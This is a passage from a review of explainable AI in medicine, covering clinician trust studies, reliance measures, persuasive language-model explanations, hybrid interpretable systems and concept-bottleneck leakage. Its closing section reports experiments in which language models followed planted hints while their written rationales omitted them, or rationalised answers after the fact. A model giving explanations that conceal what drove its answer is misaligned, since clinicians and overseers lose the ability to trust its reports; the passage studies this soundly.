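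The two results can both be right. A link to a guideline gives an oncologist something familiar to check, but more detail about a model may only give a clinician more to read. Clinicians in Rosenbacke and colleagues' review complained about the effort involved. In an interview study of physicians and pharmacists who prescribe cancer drugs, some skipped explanations because they seemed long, repetitive or irrelevant, and others looked at them only to confirm what they already thought. An explanation that people skip can't do much for their trust, though researchers might find an effect if they make people read it.

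An explanation's format can affect trust more than its content. *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format* (2024) compared SHAP with occlusion, a simpler method that removes one feature at a time and records how much the prediction changes. Members of the public and medical students reported understanding occlusion explanations better and trusting them more. But when the researchers accounted for format, the only clear difference was between occlusion explanations written as text and SHAP explanations drawn as charts. Participants apparently preferred text to charts, and the method made little difference.

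A preference like this can disappear once someone explains the chart. *Prescribing a dose of transparency* reports interviews with cardiovascular professionals about several types of explanation. Several found the labels and units of a SHAP chart unclear, and one said, "I don't know what a SHAP value is." After a brief explanation, most found the chart intuitive and liked its bars and colours. They also wanted normal ranges added to show whether a patient's value was unusual. A selection pattern would need similar help, since few clinicians will know whether a coefficient of 0.26 is large.

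Another of these interviewees approved of the chart because it ranked a blood marker of heart failure highest, as the interviewee would have guessed. Checking for agreement with medical knowledge is sensible, but it is a weak test because a model can rank the right marker highest and still be wrong about the patient.

In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026), being able to inspect the AI's evidence made kidney specialists and obstetricians more confident in their diagnoses. But their trust collapsed when the AI gave weight to something that made no medical sense, such as a value of zero. They learned from disagreements with the AI only if its reasons were clinically plausible, and otherwise dismissed its findings as errors.

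This reaction protects patients from a faulty model, but it could cause trouble for a programme that learns from little data. A clinician who sees one estimate that looks odd by chance might conclude that the whole programme is broken. The same clinician would not see that estimate if shown only the messages. Teams that show selection patterns early would probably need to explain that some strange results are normal.

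### When clinicians want an explanation

Most clinicians say, when asked, that explanations matter. In the acute-care survey, 79% said that understanding an AI's outputs increases their trust, but only 47% called AI's insights reliable. The tools they knew may have been hard to understand, in which case better explanations would close the gap. The same percentages could also arise if clinicians understood the tools well enough and had seen them make mistakes.

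*Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support* reports interviews with HIV clinicians about a system that flags patients at high risk. The clinicians wanted to know why the system had flagged someone before deciding what to do, but they mostly looked for an explanation when its prediction differed from their own judgement. They expected to come to trust the system by using it alongside their usual practice for a while and seeing how often it agreed with their reasoning.

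This would help explain why experiments disagree. Many show an explanation with every case, including those in which the clinician already agrees with the AI and has little use for one. The average effect may then be small even if explanations matter a lot in the few cases where the clinician and the AI disagree. A persuasive explanation can also do the most good or harm in those cases.

It also suggests that clinicians may seldom look at the record of a programme that chooses messages by itself. A doctor who thinks a patient is low-risk will notice when the software flags that patient, but is unlikely to have an opinion about which exercise message the patient should get on a given afternoon, so the programme's choice will rarely be surprising. Clinicians would need some other reason to inspect the record, such as a patient's complaint or a scheduled review.

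Trust also changes with use. The Australian critical-care staff interviewed for *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* linked explanations to trust at two stages. Explanations first help clinicians judge whether a tool is likely to be useful, and later contribute to what they learn from using it. Most experiments last a single session, so they can measure only the first stage.

The same study looked at how different methods can explain the same prediction differently, a problem that clinicians rarely see in experiments. One method might attribute an alert mainly to a patient's heart rate and another mainly to age. A clinician who sees only one explanation may take it to be the definitive reason for the alert. A directly readable rule has an advantage because its own terms and weights determine the choice. Clinicians therefore have good reason to trust its explanation more, but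 few of the trust studies have tested whether they do.

Explanations also can't make up for information that the model lacks. The kidney specialists and obstetricians withheld trust on matters the AI could not observe, such as physical signs and how the patient was feeling. A clinician who considers stress important might likewise, with good reason, trust the programme less after reading that the exercise study's bandit did not take stress into account.

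### Experience, and what the questionnaires measure

Experienced clinicians tend to trust AI less than their junior colleagues do, according to *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*. This is reasonable if they make fewer mistakes and so gain less from its help. In the blood-product experiment, faculty who saw only the result also relied on the AI less than residents did, with an average weight of advice of 0.34 compared with 0.51. With the clinical interpretation, both groups reached 0.73. Faculty trust rose from 24.6 to 30.6, slightly more than residents' trust did. Senior doctors may have been sceptical of a bare number but willing to listen to a medical argument, although the experiment included only about 11 of them.

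Other work suggests that explanations are most useful to people with less experience. *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model* summarises a study by Wysocki and colleagues, which found that explanations supported less experienced staff and helped with ambiguous cases, but took extra effort and could encourage people to see what they expected. In the X-ray experiment with 223 doctors, marks on the image helped emergency and internal medicine doctors diagnose more accurately, but did not help radiologists. Neither group became more confident in its diagnoses. Explanations can evidently help doctors without making them more confident, so a study that measured only confidence would miss this benefit.

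Researchers also mean different things by trust. Mertz, Toskovich and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring trust factors in AI-healthcare integration*, reviewed 40 studies of trust in healthcare AI, including studies of patients. Only 15 defined trust, and no two used the same definition. Some defined it as a willingness to rely on a system, others as an attitude or an ongoing process between people. In Rosenbacke and colleagues' review, one of the studies that found no effect measured trust by radiologists' confidence in their own readings of knee scans. This result may not concern trust in AI, because radiologists can be confident in their readings without trusting the AI.

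Many questionnaires partly measure whether people like what they see. In the blood-product experiment, satisfaction with the explanation rose by about 13 points between the first version and the last, while trust rose by about 5 on a scale of the same length. Much of the gain in satisfaction was almost inevitable because the first version had no explanation. Trust scores may contain a milder form of the same effect. A system that gives explanations looks more finished and more thoughtfully designed for the user, and people may rate it higher for that when they answer general questions about confidence and reliability.

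Clinicians' ratings of their own understanding are not a safe substitute for measuring it. Ud Din and colleagues describe a study in which 27 ophthalmologists saw six types of AI output and often thought they understood them better than they did. A clinician who misreads an explanation can find it clear, agree with it and report more trust as a result.

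## Whether explanations help clinicians follow good advice and reject bad

An explanation that makes a clinician trust an AI more helps the patient when the AI is right and harms them when it is wrong. Experiments on explanations therefore need to record clinicians' responses to correct and incorrect advice separately. In some of the largest experiments that did so, explanations made people more likely to follow both.

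### How researchers measure reliance

The blood-product experiment measured reliance by weight of advice, which is

(first estimate − final estimate) / (first estimate − AI's estimate)

The weight clinicians give to advice falls below 0 if they move away from it and exceeds 1 if they overshoot it. Different behaviour can produce the same average weight. One doctor might move halfway toward the AI's recommendation every time, while another fully adopts half of the recommendations and ignores the rest. Both average 0.5, but the second may have accepted all the good recommendations and rejected all the bad ones.

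When the answer is a category, such as a diagnosis, researchers count how often people switch to the AI's answer. Measuring either switching or weight of advice requires an answer given before the person sees the advice. If the advice comes first, researchers can count only agreement, which overstates reliance because clinicians would have given some of the same answers anyway. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025), a study of ultrasound scans, clinicians' estimates fell within the AI's range 35% of the time before they had seen that range.

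Neither agreement nor switching shows whether a clinician relied on the AI appropriately. Researchers can check whether an AI's diagnosis was right, but a numerical estimate is rarely exactly right, so Nicolson and colleagues compare the AI's error with the error in the clinician's first estimate. Reliance is appropriate unless the clinician moves toward a worse estimate, which is over-reliance, or fails to move toward a better one, which is under-reliance.

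Under this definition, a clinician can be over-relying on the AI even when moving towards its estimate makes their own more accurate. Suppose a pregnancy is at 30 weeks. A clinician first estimates 28, sees the AI's estimate of 33, and settles on 30. The final estimate is correct, but the change counts as over-reliance because the AI was further off than the clinician's first estimate. Averaging two estimates that err in opposite directions is often sensible, so the measure can classify good judgement as over-reliance.

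All measures of appropriate reliance need a known correct answer, such as a biopsy result showing whether a mole was cancerous. The exercise programme has no equivalent, because nobody can find out whether a particular person would have walked more on Tuesday after a different message. Researchers could test whether clinicians' changes improve results on average, but not whether each decision was right.

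### Why more trust can lower accuracy

Suppose a clinician working alone diagnoses 80 of 100 cases correctly, and an AI diagnoses 70 correctly. Both are right in 60 cases and both are wrong in 10. Only the clinician is right in 20 cases, and only the AI is right in the other 10.

Without explanations, the clinician switches to the AI's answer in 20% of these disagreements, whether or not the AI is right. This corrects 2 errors and introduces 4, so the number of correct answers falls to 78. Suppose explanations raise trust equally for right and wrong advice, and the clinician switches 60% of the time. This corrects 6 errors and introduces 12, leaving 74 correct answers.

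The same change in behaviour helps when the AI is better. The last column is for a hypothetical AI that is right in 90 cases, including 15 that the clinician gets wrong, and wrong in 5 that the clinician gets right.

| How often the clinician switches | Correct with the 70% AI | Correct with the 90% AI |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 80 | 80 |
| 20% of the time, whether the AI is right or wrong | 78 | 82 |
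| 60% of the time, whether the AI is right or wrong | 74 | 86 |
| 60% when the AI is right, never when it is wrong | 86 | 89 |

In the first three rows, the clinician's accuracy with the AI is *H* + *s*(*A* − *H*), where *H* is the clinician's accuracy alone, *A* is the AI's accuracy and *s* is the switching rate. More switching raises accuracy if the AI is more accurate than the clinician and lowers it if the AI is less accurate. Explanations would therefore raise accuracy by 4 points in an experiment with the better AI and lower it by 4 points in one with the worse AI, even though the clinician is equally bad at spotting errors in both. The explanation helps the clinician tell good advice from bad only in the last row.

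### Two studies from 2023

In a 2023 JAMA trial, Jabbour and colleagues gave clinicians written cases of hospital patients along with predictions from AI models, some of which were deliberately biased. The scoping review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* lists the trial among studies in which incorrect advice lowered diagnostic performance and among those in which explanations had no effect on performance. Explanations therefore did not reliably protect against a biased model in this trial.

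In the same year, Nagendran and colleagues studied how AI recommendations affect prescribing in intensive care. Nicolson and colleagues report that, in this study, how useful doctors said the explanations were did not correlate with how much the explanations influenced their prescriptions. A hospital therefore could not have used a satisfaction survey to tell whether explanations were changing treatment.

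Later experiments have tested explanations written by language models, which can produce a medical argument for almost any recommendation. These experiments have also looked more closely at who benefits from explanations and who is misled.

### The persuasiveness experiment

Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, recruited 257 medical students in their clinical years at a Chinese teaching hospital. Each student worked through 15 cases, for 3,855 decisions in all. Each case described a patient and listed five drugs, only one of which was correct. The student divided 100 percentage points among the drugs, saw a recommendation from GPT-4o, and divided the points again. Students earned more for putting more points on the correct drug, and their accuracy also raised money for patients with the nerve disease ALS.

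GPT-4o was right about 73% of the time. The students had averaged 62% on a separate test beforehand. The researchers randomly assigned the students to see recommendations with or without a written explanation.

| Measure | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Probability given to the correct drug, AI right | 87.4% | 93.7% |
| Probability given to the correct drug, AI wrong | 14.3% | 9.4% |
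| Accuracy the students' updating implied, AI right | 83.9% | 88.2% |
| Accuracy the students' updating implied, AI wrong | 75.8% | 79.2% |

Explanations raised accuracy by 6.3 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 4.9 when it was wrong. Because the AI was usually right, the net effect was a gain of about 3.3 points. If the two effects stayed the same, explanations would lower accuracy overall only if the AI were right less than about 44% of the time. Explanations also made students more certain of their answers, slightly more so when the AI was wrong.

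To explain these results, Khanna and colleagues start from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence. Let *p* be the probability a student first gives to the drug that the AI then recommends, and μ the AI's accuracy. When the AI is wrong, the model treats each of the other four drugs as equally likely to be the correct one. The student's new probability for the recommended drug is

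*p*μψ / ( *p*μψ + (1 − *p*)(1 − μ)/4 ), where ψ = e^(λ*q*)

The persuasiveness weight ψ depends on how good the explanation seems (*q*, from 0 to 1) and how easily explanations sway the student (λ). Without an explanation, ψ is 1 and the formula is ordinary Bayesian updating.

Suppose a student initially gives the recommended drug a 30% probability. With μ at 0.73, this should rise to about 82% without an explanation and about 90% with a persuasive one that doubles the weight (ψ = 2). If the recommendation is wrong and the student initially gave the correct drug a 40% probability, that probability drops to about 10% without the explanation and 6% with it.

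The key assumption is that explanations for wrong recommendations seem just as good, on average, as those for right ones. A language model writes its explanation to fit its answer, whether or not that answer is correct. If so, students who take a convincing explanation as a sign of accuracy will give extra weight to good and bad advice alike. The assumption is plausible for a fluent language model, but explanations of confusing cases might well be vaguer, in which case their quality would give some indication of whether the advice is right.

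The bottom half of the table comes from running the formula backward. For each decision, the researchers calculated how accurate a perfectly rational student would have to think the AI was to change their mind that much. A student who goes from 30% to 85%, for instance, is treating the AI as about 77% accurate. (The paper gives 85% for this example, but its own formula gives 77%.)

When the AI was right, students with explanations updated as if it were 88.2% accurate, 15.2 points above its true accuracy. Without explanations, they were already 10.9 points above it, so explanations account for less than a third of the excess. The persuasiveness weight can't account for the rest, because there was no explanation to persuade students. The instructions may have contributed, since they described the AI's accuracy only as above 70%, which was consistent with a guess of 85%.

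Students also gave less weight to wrong advice than to right advice. The difference was 8.1 points without explanations and 9.0 with them, so explanations did not shrink it. Khanna and colleagues nevertheless conclude that explanations made students worse at telling right advice from wrong, because explanations increased the size of students' revisions more after wrong advice than after right advice. Revision size is a less clear sign of harm than the fall in accuracy when the AI was wrong, because people are more likely to disagree with wrong advice to begin with and so have further to move if they accept it.

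### Who gains and who loses

The harm fell mainly on students whose first choice was correct. When the AI was wrong, explanations cut the probability these students gave to the correct drug from 35.7% to 21.3%. When the AI was right, explanations added only 0.6 points. For these students to benefit overall, the AI would have to be right in about 96% of the cases they first got right. Students whose first choice was wrong gained 13.9 points from explanations when the AI was right and lost only 1.3 when it was wrong.

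Khanna and colleagues therefore suggest giving explanations selectively. One proposal is to explain only the recommendations in which the AI is highly confident. This seems unpromising here, because the AI was right in 74.4% of those cases, barely more than its average. The other proposal is to give explanations only to less competent users. They estimate that this would raise accuracy by 4.7 points, compared with 3.3 for explaining everything, but the 4.7-point estimate has a standard error of 2.1, so the advantage is far from certain. Telling doctors that they get explanations because they did badly on a test would also be awkward.

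Explanations also did harm when the AI expressed uncertainty. Some students saw a single recommendation, and others saw the AI's top two choices with probabilities, such as 70% and 30%. When the AI's first choice was wrong, explanations lowered accuracy by 3.1 points among students who saw a single recommendation and by 6.6 points among those who saw probabilities. The difference between these drops could easily be chance, though Khanna and colleagues conclude that probabilities make explanations more harmful. After wrong advice, students who saw probabilities with explanations still gave the correct drug more weight (11.6%) than students who saw a single recommendation with an explanation (7.3%) or without one (10.4%). One likely reason is that the AI's second choice was sometimes the correct drug.

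The same could happen when a language model justifies its choice of behaviour change technique. If its justifications sound equally good for helpful and unhelpful choices, reading them will make a clinician more likely to approve either kind.

### Ten clinicians, three stages

The students' advice came with medical arguments, but explanations can also be pictures. Nicolson and colleagues asked nine sonographers and one obstetric registrar to estimate gestational age (how far along a pregnancy is) from 65 ultrasound images of fetal heads. They did this three times, at least a day apart. They first worked without AI, then saw the AI's estimate as a range of about two weeks, and finally saw an explanation as well. The explanation matched parts of the image to parts of earlier scans to show that the fetus looked like others of a certain age.

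| Measure | No AI | Prediction | Prediction and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error | 23.5 days | 15.7 days | 14.3 days |
| Estimates within the AI's range | 35% | 70% | 73% |
| Weight of advice | n/a | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Appropriate reliance | n/a | 65.8% | 69.2% |
| Agreement with "I trust the algorithm" (1 to 5) | n/a | 3.30 | 3.00 |
| Confidence in their own estimates (1 to 5) | 3.18 | 3.33 | 3.39 |

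The prediction clearly helped. The explanation made no significant difference to error, trust or any measure of reliance, though confidence rose slightly. The 95% confidence interval for its effect on error, calculated from the individual results, runs from a reduction of about 4.5 days to an increase of about 1.7 days, so a useful benefit remains possible. Practice could also account for some of the improvement, because everyone saw the explanations last.

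Results varied widely between individuals. Six people had smaller errors with explanations, by up to 7.1 days, and four had larger ones, by up to 4.6 days. Some of these changes are too small to mean anything. Two people stayed within the AI's range on every image in both stages, yet their errors still changed by 1.1 and 0.4 days.

Some of the larger changes seem to reflect how much people used the AI. One participant's agreement with it rose from 49% of images to 98%, and their error fell by 7.1 days. Another's agreement fell from 97% to 69%, and their error rose by 4.4 days. This second participant stopped looking at the AI's predictions and wrote that the explanations "made me lose interest in what the algorithm thought". The AI's average error was only 9.4 days, so ignoring it made this person less accurate. In the final stage, under-reliance was about twice as common as over-reliance,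 and most people would probably have done better to follow the AI more.

Age, experience and prior opinions about AI did not predict who would benefit. People who said afterward that the explanations had helped tended to improve (correlation of 0.74 between perceived help and reduced error). In the 2023 prescribing study, perceived usefulness was uninformative, but ten people are too few to settle the disagreement. A hospital also couldn't use such ratings to decide in advance who should see explanations.

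The clinicians were not trained for this exact task. They normally measure the fetal head instead of judging the fetus's age by eye, and none had used heat maps to analyse images before. Several found the explanations confusing because the highlighted areas did not correspond to anything they would look at. Their average agreement that they would be comfortable using such an algorithm in practice fell from 4.3 out of 5 before the study to 3.5 afterwards.

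### Doctors and lay people with the same kinds of explanation

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, compared four forms of support for diagnosing skin conditions from photographs. One gave only the AI's prediction and its confidence. The others added a heat map, similar images with the same diagnosis, or an explanation written by a language model. The paper is a preprint, but Nature Medicine published the study in August 2026 as *Divergent impacts of explainable AI for dermatological diagnosis on clinicians versus lay people*, according to Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*.

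In the first experiment, 623 lay people judged whether each of 12 photographs showed a melanoma or a harmless mole. The AI was right about 10 and wrong about 2. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, after people saw the AI's output.

| Form of support | AI right | AI wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
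| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Language-model explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The forms rank in the same order in every column. Those that helped most when the AI was right also did the most harm when it was wrong, as the persuasiveness model would predict. The language-model explanation did best overall because the AI was right five times out of six. Compared with the prediction alone, it added 4.8 points when the AI was right and subtracted 6.5 when it was wrong. If those effects held for other models, adding the explanation would do more harm than good once the AI's accuracy fell below about 58%.

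In the second experiment, 153 primary care physicians had to name the condition themselves, which is much harder. Without AI, only 11.5% of their first-choice diagnoses were correct. The AI was right about 79% of the time, and seeing its output raised their accuracy by about 21 percentage points. The prediction alone helped most and the language-model explanation least. Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, an MIT account of the published study, reports the same ranking. But in the preprint the 8-point difference between the two was not statistically significant (p = 0.27), so it does not show that explanations made the AI less helpful.

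Xu and colleagues also found that wrong advice barely lowered the doctors' accuracy, which they attribute to the doctors' expertise. The lead author told Zewe that a clinician already has a diagnosis in mind and checks the AI against it, whereas a lay person may use the explanation to form an opinion. That is reasonable, but a simpler explanation is that doctors who are right 11.5% of the time have little accuracy to lose. Their score would not change even if, in every case, they switched from one wrong diagnosis to the AI's wrong diagnosis.

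The researchers' measure of deference has a similar problem. They class doctors as deferential if they got every case wrong in which the AI was wrong. Each doctor saw two or three such cases, so a doctor with 11.5% accuracy who ignored the AI would still be classed as deferential about 70–80% of the time. This could also partly explain why deferential doctors had done worse without AI.

Better evidence for the role of expertise comes from 320 medical students who did the same task as the doctors. The students relied on the AI more than the doctors did, whether it was right or wrong. Task difficulty can't explain this difference, although students and doctors may differ in ways other than expertise, such as their attitude to new technology.

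Language-model explanations did help the doctors judge when they were likely to be right. The correlation between their confidence and their accuracy was 0.49 with these explanations, compared with 0.08 without AI. That could matter in practice, because a doctor who knows that a diagnosis is uncertain can refer the patient to a specialist. Among lay people, the explanations weakened the link between confidence and accuracy when the AI was wrong.

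It may also matter whether clinicians give their own answer before or after seeing the AI's. Half the participants answered first, and the other half saw the AI's answer first. Final accuracy was about the same in both groups, but with language-model explanations, the share of doctors classed as deferential was 19 points higher when the AI's answer came first. Xu and colleagues recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's. This seems sensible, but one study in the scoping review found that clinicians performed better when the AI's advice came first.

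### Cases in which explanations helped

Explanations that use specialists' own vocabulary sometimes make their diagnoses more accurate. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists diagnosed 16 skin images with a plain AI and with one that gave detailed explanations in dermatological terms. Their balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to melanomas and harmless moles, was 2.8 percentage points higher with explanations. This is less than half an image out of 16, but it could matter over thousands of patients. An earlier study with 116 participants, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, found that such explanations raised confidence and trust but did not improve accuracy.

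Explanations can also expose bad advice. The scoping review found that explanations can reduce trust in error-prone systems, based on two studies in which the AI explained incorrect recommendations, one with mental health professionals using a suicide prevention system and one on diagnosing COVID-19. In two other studies, explanations made people more likely to accept correct advice, which improved their performance. An explanation that points to an irrelevant part of an X-ray may reveal the error, whereas a fluent paragraph can make the same error sound reasonable.

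The review covers 45 studies, each with at least 30 clinicians. Thirteen tested whether explanations affect performance. Five found an improvement, six found no effect, and two found that people did worse than with an AI that gave no explanation. Two of the five that found an improvement also found that explanations were more harmful when the AI was wrong. The experiment with medical students showed the same trade-off, with performance improving on average but falling in the cases where the AI failed.

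We would expect mixed results like these if explanations often increased reliance on all advice and the AI's accuracy varied between studies. The results don't prove this, because the studies also differ in their tasks, participants and explanations. In one study of chest X-rays, explanations about the particular patient improved performance more than general information about the model. When the AI was uncertain, explanations helped the experts in that study but not the other participants.

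Ud Din and colleagues found more positive results for medical imaging. Of 34 studies that looked at decision-making, 23 found a positive effect and only one found a negative effect. But most studies in their review were much smaller than those in the scoping review. They found only six studies on safety, two positive and two negative.

The scoping review explains the disagreements in terms of appropriate trust, and recommends that studies measure clinicians' attitudes, decisions and performance together. Only five of the 45 studies did so. Only two took place in real clinical settings, and one followed clinicians over time.

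Many developers have not yet tested whether explanations affect clinicians' decisions. *AI in Point-of-Care Imaging for Clinical Decision Support* reviewed 20 studies of AI for scans done at the patient's side. Two showed explanations to clinicians, and none tested whether the explanations changed a decision.

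## Systems that combine interpretable and opaque parts in diagnosis and treatment

Explaining an opaque model leaves the model unchanged. Developers can instead make part of a system interpretable and use an opaque model only where they think they need one. In the exercise programme, for example, a bandit algorithm chose the technique and a language model wrote the message. Systems for diagnosis and treatment often divide the work differently, and each has a point beyond which a clinician can't see what produced the result.

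### An opaque model describes the patient, and a readable model decides

This division suits medical images because interpretable models work poorly on raw pixels. In the Italian ALFABETO project, software reduced each COVID-19 patient's chest X-ray to five numbers, for findings such as consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid) and effusion (fluid around the lungs). A Bayesian network, which represents how variables affect one another's probabilities, combined these numbers with age, symptoms, blood tests and past illnesses to predict whether the patient needed a hospital bed or could go home.

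If a neural network produces the five numbers, a doctor can see that a high consolidation score counted towards admission, but not why the score was high. Signs of a portable X-ray machine, which hospitals use for patients too ill to walk to the scanner, might have raised it. The doctor can partly check the score by looking for consolidation on the X-ray. The doctor can't do this for features that have no clinical meaning, such as the 728 numbers that software made from each message in the diabetes project.

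### Concept bottlenecks

A concept bottleneck model bases its diagnosis on named clinical findings. One network predicts a list of findings from an image *x*, *ĉ* = *g*(*x*). For a mole, these might include an irregular border and several colours. A second, usually simpler model then predicts the diagnosis from the findings alone, *ŷ* = *f*(*ĉ*). A doctor who disagrees about the border can correct that finding and see whether the diagnosis changes.

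The trouble is that the predicted findings can carry hidden information. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defines task leakage as

*I*(*Ĉ*ᵢ; *Y*) > *I*(*C*ᵢ; *Y*)

Here *C*ᵢ is the true finding, *Ĉ*ᵢ is the model's prediction of it, and *Y* is the diagnosis. *I* is mutual information, which measures how much information one quantity contains about another. Leakage means the predicted finding contains more information about the diagnosis than the true finding does.

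Suppose 100 moles all have irregular borders, and 50 of them are melanomas. Knowing the border is irregular doesn't help tell them apart, so the true finding carries 0 bits of information about the diagnosis. Now suppose the first network outputs 0.9 for the melanomas and 0.7 for the harmless moles. Both numbers round to "irregular", so the network seems to identify borders perfectly. But the second model can separate the two groups with a cutoff of 0.8, so the predicted finding carries 1 bit. A doctor would read that the model diagnosed melanoma because of the border, but the diagnosis would depend on something else in the image. If the doctor confirmed the finding by setting it to 1, the model would call all 100 moles melanomas.

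Models are more likely to learn to encode extra information in their scores for findings when the list of findings is incomplete. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) gives the example of a model whose findings come only from local biopsies. If the outcome also depends on whether the cancer has spread, the model may learn to encode signs of spread in its biopsy scores.

A partial remedy, discussed in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), is to pass on only a yes or no for each finding. In the example, this would remove the hidden information and leave the model unable to tell melanomas from harmless moles. The developers would then at least know that their list needed another finding.

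Some designs also let the second model use an unrestricted summary of the image alongside the findings, so information can bypass the bottleneck. A test for leakage may miss this. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) measured task leakage in four types of model on artificial data. The standard concept bottleneck scored 0.052 and the worst type scored 0.108. The lowest score, 0.002, came from a model whose concepts leaked almost nothing because it predicted the label from the image without using them. Developers also need to check that changing a finding changes the diagnosis.

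In two studies covered by Ud Din and colleagues' review of medical imaging, clinicians judging clinical relevance preferred explanations in terms of findings to heat maps and similar methods. But clinicians cannot tell from the screen whether a finding carries hidden information.

### Sending only some patients to the opaque model

*Gaining Free or Low-Cost Transparency with Interpretable Partial Substitute* (2018) describes a routing system that gives each case to an interpretable model first. If that model covers the case, for example because one of its rules applies, it makes the prediction. Otherwise the case goes to an opaque model. *Hybrid Predictive Model* (2019) defines the system's transparency as the share of cases that the interpretable model handles, so transparency ranges from 0 for an opaque model alone to 1 for an interpretable model alone.

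The system's accuracy is

accuracy = *T* × *a*ᵣ + (1 − *T*) × *a*ₒ

where *T* is transparency, *a*ᵣ is the readable model's accuracy on the cases it keeps, and *a*ₒ is the opaque model's accuracy on the rest. The table applies this to 1,000 invented patients, with the easiest cases going to the readable model first.

| Transparency | Correct answers from the readable model | Correct answers from the opaque model | Overall accuracy |
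|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | none | 900 of 1,000 | 90.0% |
| 60% | 564 of 600 | 330 of 400 | 89.4% |
| 80% | 714 of 800 | 160 of 200 | 87.4% |
| 100% | 844 of 1,000 | none | 84.4% |

Raising transparency from 0% to 60% loses only six correct answers, because both models do well on easy cases, but going from 60% to 100% loses another 50. *Learning Hybrid Interpretable Models* (2023) compares systems by this trade-off and looks for a "sweet spot", which in the example would be around 60%.

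A system with 60% transparency can still be opaque in the cases where a clinician is most likely to want an explanation. In the second row, the opaque model handles the difficult cases, which are 40% of the patients, and makes 70 of the 106 errors. The percentage also depends on who the patients are. A hospital with more unusual cases than the one that supplied the data would send more patients to the opaque model, so its transparency would be lower with the same software.

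### Rules around a language model

Developers can also have a language model draft a free-text diagnosis or recommendation from a patient's notes, within limits set by rules or guidelines. How much protection this gives depends on how the developers enforce those limits.

A prompt instruction is the weakest way to restrict a language model to another model's results. *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* describes AICare, a system for kidney specialists and obstetricians. Its prompt instructed the language model to base its summary strictly on numbers from a separate risk model, but the language model still flagged "digestive system disease" for a patient whose value for that feature was zero.

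Training can make a language model more likely to apply diagnostic criteria, but it doesn't guarantee that the model will identify every unmet criterion. *Uncertainty-aware large language models for explainable disease diagnosis* describes ConfiDx, a language model trained to explain diagnoses and point out uncertainty. In one case, the notes contained evidence of acute liver failure but nothing that ruled out earlier cirrhosis. ConfiDx's output identified this as an unmet criterion and listed a sudden worsening of cirrhosis as another possibility. A doctor could then check the patient's history for cirrhosis.

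A separate program that checks the language model's output can enforce a rule more reliably, for example by rejecting any prescription for a drug on the patient's allergy list. The clinician can read that rule and rely on it, but the rule doesn't explain why the model recommended one permitted drug over another.

### Whether a written rationale shows what drove the answer

The language model's explanation of its answer can fill that gap only if it is faithful, meaning that it reflects what produced the answer. An explanation can make medical sense without being faithful.

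The clearest evidence comes from experiments in which researchers know what changed the model's answer. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) gave ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini Pro 2.5 the same 100 medical exam questions. When they added a false hint such as "The correct answer is option B", the models chose the hinted answer 74 to 85% of the time, and their accuracy fell by 65 to 74 percentage points. Claude mentioned the hint in about half of its explanations, while ChatGPT and Gemini almost never did. A doctor reading an explanation that left out the hint would have seen medical arguments for an answer the model had taken from it. Something similar could happen when a referral letter suggests the wrong diagnosis, though a letter is less blunt than these hints.

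*A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) cites earlier work with similar results. Turpin and colleagues steered models' answers with biasing features in the prompt that the models' explanations never mentioned. Arcuschin and colleagues found that models rationalised their answers after the fact even when given realistic prompts without such bias, though the rates varied widely between models.

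Other experiments test whether a model's answer changes when the evidence it cites is removed. Afolabi and colleagues had the models quote the part of the question behind each step of their reasoning, then blanked out one quotation at a time. Only about 10% of these removals changed the answer. This is limited evidence that the models didn't rely on the quoted text, because a good diagnosis often rests on several findings and wouldn't change if one were removed.

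They also report that removals corrected wrong answers at a higher rate than they made right answers wrong, and take this as a sign of unfaithful reasoning. But ChatGPT had only eight wrong answers to begin with, and 92 right ones. The removals slightly lowered average accuracy for all three models.

Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, ran a similar test on six models with 150 questions. Removing a clinical concept that the model had cited changed its answer 23.3% of the time (21% when the original answer was right and 40% when it was wrong). They interpret this as a sign that models reach many right answers through shortcuts.

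Random variation could explain part of this pattern. OpenBioLLM gave its usual answer in only 73% of repeated runs of the same question. If the removal test used the same settings, most of its 28% rate of changed answers could be due to chance. Models are also probably less consistent on questions they get wrong, which would make removals seem to have a larger effect on those questions. MedGemma gave its usual answer 96% of the time, so chance is a less likely explanation for its 23% rate of changed answers.

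Researchers can also edit the question and check whether the rationale changes to match. Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, changed details such as the severity of a condition or the patient's age and sex. For 72.9% of these edits, the model neither mentioned the new detail nor changed its answer. Keeping the answer was usually reasonable, since two clinicians who reviewed 197 edited questions found the original answer still defensible in 98.5% of them. A rationale may also leave out a detail that doesn't matter. But some rationales clearly described the wrong question. After the researchers replaced "acute" mountain sickness with "chronic", Llama-3.1-8B's rationale still discussed the acute form.

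Deliberately damaging the written reasoning also left the models' accuracy about the same, which suggests the models did not depend on it much. The models whose reasoning the researchers could read were mostly small or old by 2026, so newer ones may do better.

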